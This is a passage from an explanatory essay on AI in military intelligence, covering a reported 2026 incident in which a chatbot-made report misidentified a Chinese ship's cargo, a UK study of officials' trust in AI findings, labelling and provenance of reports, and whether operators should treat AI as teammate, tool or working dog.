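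The system's choice of where to look can produce a subtler kind of false support. If it sends the drone back to the same airfield because of its first finding, it will probably find more crates there, and it will find none at the airfields it doesn't visit. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which a biased model influences what data people collect and then becomes more confident on the new data. They compare this narrowing of attention to searching one haystack repeatedly and ignoring the rest of the field.

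One of their participants suggested comparing the outputs of several models, which helps if the models make different mistakes. If the models were trained on similar images, or were all given the clerk's warning, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the second line of the table.

### The report about a Chinese ship

A machine's mistake can spread widely once it looks like an ordinary report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), covers an intelligence report that circulated across the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

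According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst in Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

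That second use of AI probably did much to mislead commanders. Readers tend to have some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the finished report had the format they knew from careful work. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to board the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready, and military aircraft were already in the air.

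Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They called off the boarding. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

#### Who trusted what

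Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits an analyst who could have checked the chatbot's answer and didn't, but it fits the commanders less well because they may not have known that a machine was involved. If they didn't know, they were trusting a colleague, a format and a chain of command.

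Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the data's origins.

The commanders also had reason to be wary of the claim itself. Suppose one in a hundred ships that attract this kind of attention carries nuclear components. A report that multiplies the odds by 8, as the clerk's warnings do, would raise the chance to only about 7%, and even one that multiplies them by 100 would raise it to only about 50%. The one in a hundred is invented, and officers with other intelligence on the ship may have started with a much higher estimate. But the rarer the event, the more it matters whether a report contains evidence beyond a chatbot's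 reading of a manifest.

#### What remains unknown

| Unknown | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the ship was carrying | The chatbot may have confused similar goods or been wrong altogether |
| What the analyst asked | A leading question could have prompted the answer |
| What the signals intelligence contained | Misreading a real intercept and inventing a fact need different remedies |
| How officials found the error | A routine check would catch the next one, but a lucky hunch might not |

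Three US senators who wrote about the case called it a "potential" hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model makes up. Their caution seems right, since the public accounts don't show whether the chatbot invented the nuclear link or misread something real.

Many outlets repeated the story but added little to CNN's evidence. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP wire story, relies on the same four anonymous people, who may have heard parts of the story from one another. US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, and the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN.

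The Jerusalem Post's retelling, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, changed who caught the mistake. In its version, a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In the CNN text, the analyst had written the report and officials made the discovery. This case gives no reason to believe that analysts catch such errors themselves, though a reader of the Post's version might conclude that they do.

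Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate this incident and the Minab strike, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and any that nobody caught may not be recorded as errors.

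### Labels and records of origin

A label on the ship report might have led someone to examine it earlier. But it isn't obvious that readers should always know a machine helped, and the Turing Institute's study found that officials and analysts were wary of too much detail.

#### What British officials did with AI intelligence

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. Hughes and colleagues spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials from across government. The exercise was about election security and used made-up outputs from a plausible classification system.

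The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to spot an event than to work out its cause, and they wanted support from sources that a person could interpret. They thought an AI finding justified investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action. The commanders in the ship case might have reacted the same way if they had known what they were reading.

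The officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The exercise also didn't measure whether closer examination led to better decisions. The study covered strategic decisions by senior officials and left out tactical use, where an operator may have a minute to act.

Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for the limits of AI-based intelligence, and guidance on when to mention AI at all. Final reports would stay readable for non-specialists, with technical details available on request. The government would offer training, optional expert briefings before major decisions, and a formal programme for approving the AI systems that analysts use. The UK government's announcement of the study, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, also stresses continuous monitoring that involves human judgement.

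Most participants thought that a final report usually needs only a statement that AI played a part. The analyst who signs it is still responsible for checking the model's error rates. This arrangement makes sense for a minister, who has no time to learn about classifiers, but it depends entirely on the analyst, whose check failed in the ship case.

#### Labelling machine-made products

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, labels machine-made products. The label gives readers reason to ask further questions but doesn't provide the answers. The operator reading the drone system's summary would learn from such a label that software had written it, which was already obvious, but not that two of its inputs came from the clerk.

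A label also becomes less useful as more reports carry it. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 reports a day and has the staff to trace 20 to their originals. If 20 reports have the label, the staff can trace them all, but if 90 have it, they can trace fewer than a quarter. The American military may be moving towards the second case. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose technology the Pentagon planned to put on classified networks to synthesise data and support decisions.

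Readers might distrust every report with the label. If 90 of 100 labelled reports are true and a reader rejects 50 of the 100 without checking them, the reader will on average discard 45 true reports to get rid of 5 false ones. Readers might equally trust labelled reports too readily. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar in daily life, but familiarity doesn't make a particular system more accurate. A good test would give officers a mixture of true and false reports, show the labels to only some officers, and count how many true and false reports each group accepts.

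#### Recording where each statement came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. For the drone system's summary, a useful record would link each statement to its original and give the time of observation, the software version, the question put to the system and any changes a person made. The record would show that the B3 warning and the brigade's summary both drew on the clerk's message, so the crew would know to stop at 0.77.

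This differs from a model card, which Hughes and colleagues also discuss. A model card is a standard description of a model's training data, intended use and known limits. The officer could learn from a card that nobody had tested the classifier on crates, but not that the brigade had copied the clerk, because the card describes the model and doesn't change from one report to the next.

Records have weaknesses too. A language model can cite a real document that doesn't support its statement, so someone has to check the document. Hughes and colleagues note that checking by hand could use up whatever time the AI had saved. An operator with only a minute needs a summary such as "one independent source, last observation 17:00", and must then trust the program that counted the sources, though that program can be simple if every report lists the ID numbers of the reports it is based on.

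Evidence since 2024 gives some support to tracing reports and little to relying on rules alone. Officials stopped the boarding by going back to the material the report was based on. But the Pentagon's principles already required its AI to be traceable, as Schuler points out, and the report still circulated. CNN found that organisations used different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

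After the Minab strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it would re-examine the underlying intelligence before making recommendations, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Keating. This addresses the problem of outdated records if the system has access to newer ones. It would help less with the ship report, because similar software rechecking the same manifest could have made the same mistake. Measuring how often the upgrade catches outdated records would help show its value.

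### Whether to call the system a teammate

Researchers also disagree about what the operator's relationship with such a system should be. The word used for that relationship could affect how operators behave. In Lewandowsky and colleagues' experiments, operators' reliance on an automatic controller followed their trust in it less closely when they thought it was a person.

#### The case for teammates

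Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, want operators to see AI as an adaptive teammate. The operator and the machine would exchange explanations, learn from each other and adjust how much authority the machine has. This suits the drone system in some ways. If the operator knows that the enemy uses the same crates for tents, a system that can revise its summary in response is more useful than one that can only repeat its label.

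Maathuis and Cools tested the idea in a computer simulation of an hour's planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. In the model, the machine's authority changes at a rate of:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Shared awareness is how closely the human's picture of the situation matches the machine's. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The second and third terms are both 0.0875 and cancel out, so the whole 0.18 rise in authority comes from trust.

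This rule may be fine if the operator's trust is well founded, but if the operator overtrusts the machine, the rule gives the machine more authority than it should have. In the simulation, both partners improved for the first half hour, but under high uncertainty trust then collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the machine's autonomy. The researchers chose the starting values and weights, and no people took part, so the results show how the proposed rules behave but not how a crew would.

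The strongest reason not to call the drone system a teammate is that the word leads people to expect what they would from a human colleague, who would care what happens to them, speak up when worried and share responsibility for a bad decision. The system may express concern in well-chosen words without being able to do any of this as a colleague would. An operator might also count its opinion as independent when it only repeats what the same system reported as processor.

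#### The case for tools

If the system is a tool, responsibility stays with the people who choose, test and use it. An analyst is responsible for how they use a chatbot's output, just as a gunner is responsible for checking the sights. The Maritime Executive reports that companies adopting AI similarly hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it. Calling the system a tool also helps people ask useful questions about what it is for and where it fails.

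Unlike ordinary tools, an AI system can decide which reports to merge and how strongly to word a warning. A user can learn the faults of a rifle sight from a short list, but a system that adapts to new situations may fail in ways that no list covers. Calling the system a tool can also hide its influence. Few people mention in a report that they used a word processor, and an analyst who thinks of a chatbot the same way may not mention it either, so readers take the machine's conclusion for the analyst's own.

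#### Operators as animal handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a third model, at least as a starting point. It treats autonomous and opaque AI systems somewhat like working dogs, and the people who work with them as handlers instead of users. A handler can't see a dog's reasoning but can learn, by training with it, when its alerts are dependable and when it is tired or distracted. The handler also remains answerable for what the dog does, so someone is always responsible.

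Wood separates two kinds of trust, following the psychologists Malle and Ullman. Performance trust concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A drone might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of nearby civilians. A regular unit fighting another army could trust it highly, while peacekeepers would not. A drone that strikes less often because it has safeguards for civilians might score lower on reliability but still be the better choice.

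The drone system's good record of finding decoys isn't enough reason to accept its proposal. A handler would also know how the system behaves better than someone who had only read a test score, particularly after exercises in poor light or with unfamiliar cargo.

The comparison is weak because a handler can rely next month on what they learned about a dog this month, while an update can change the drone system's behaviour overnight. A thousand other handlers may also be using the same software. If a thousand dogs each have an independent 5% chance of missing a scent, about fifty will miss it, but an enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools one copy of a classifier may fool them all. Unlike a dog, the system can also write persuasive summaries.

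Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and wants to remove the parts that don't fit. The eventual aim is for people to view these systems as collaborators, so the handler model leads back towards treating them as teammates, with the problems that brings. In the meantime, a force that adopted the handler model would treat a system that had a major update as a new animal, and have the operator train with it before going back on watch. If updates came every month, crews would either spend much of their time retraining or keep using old versions with known faults.
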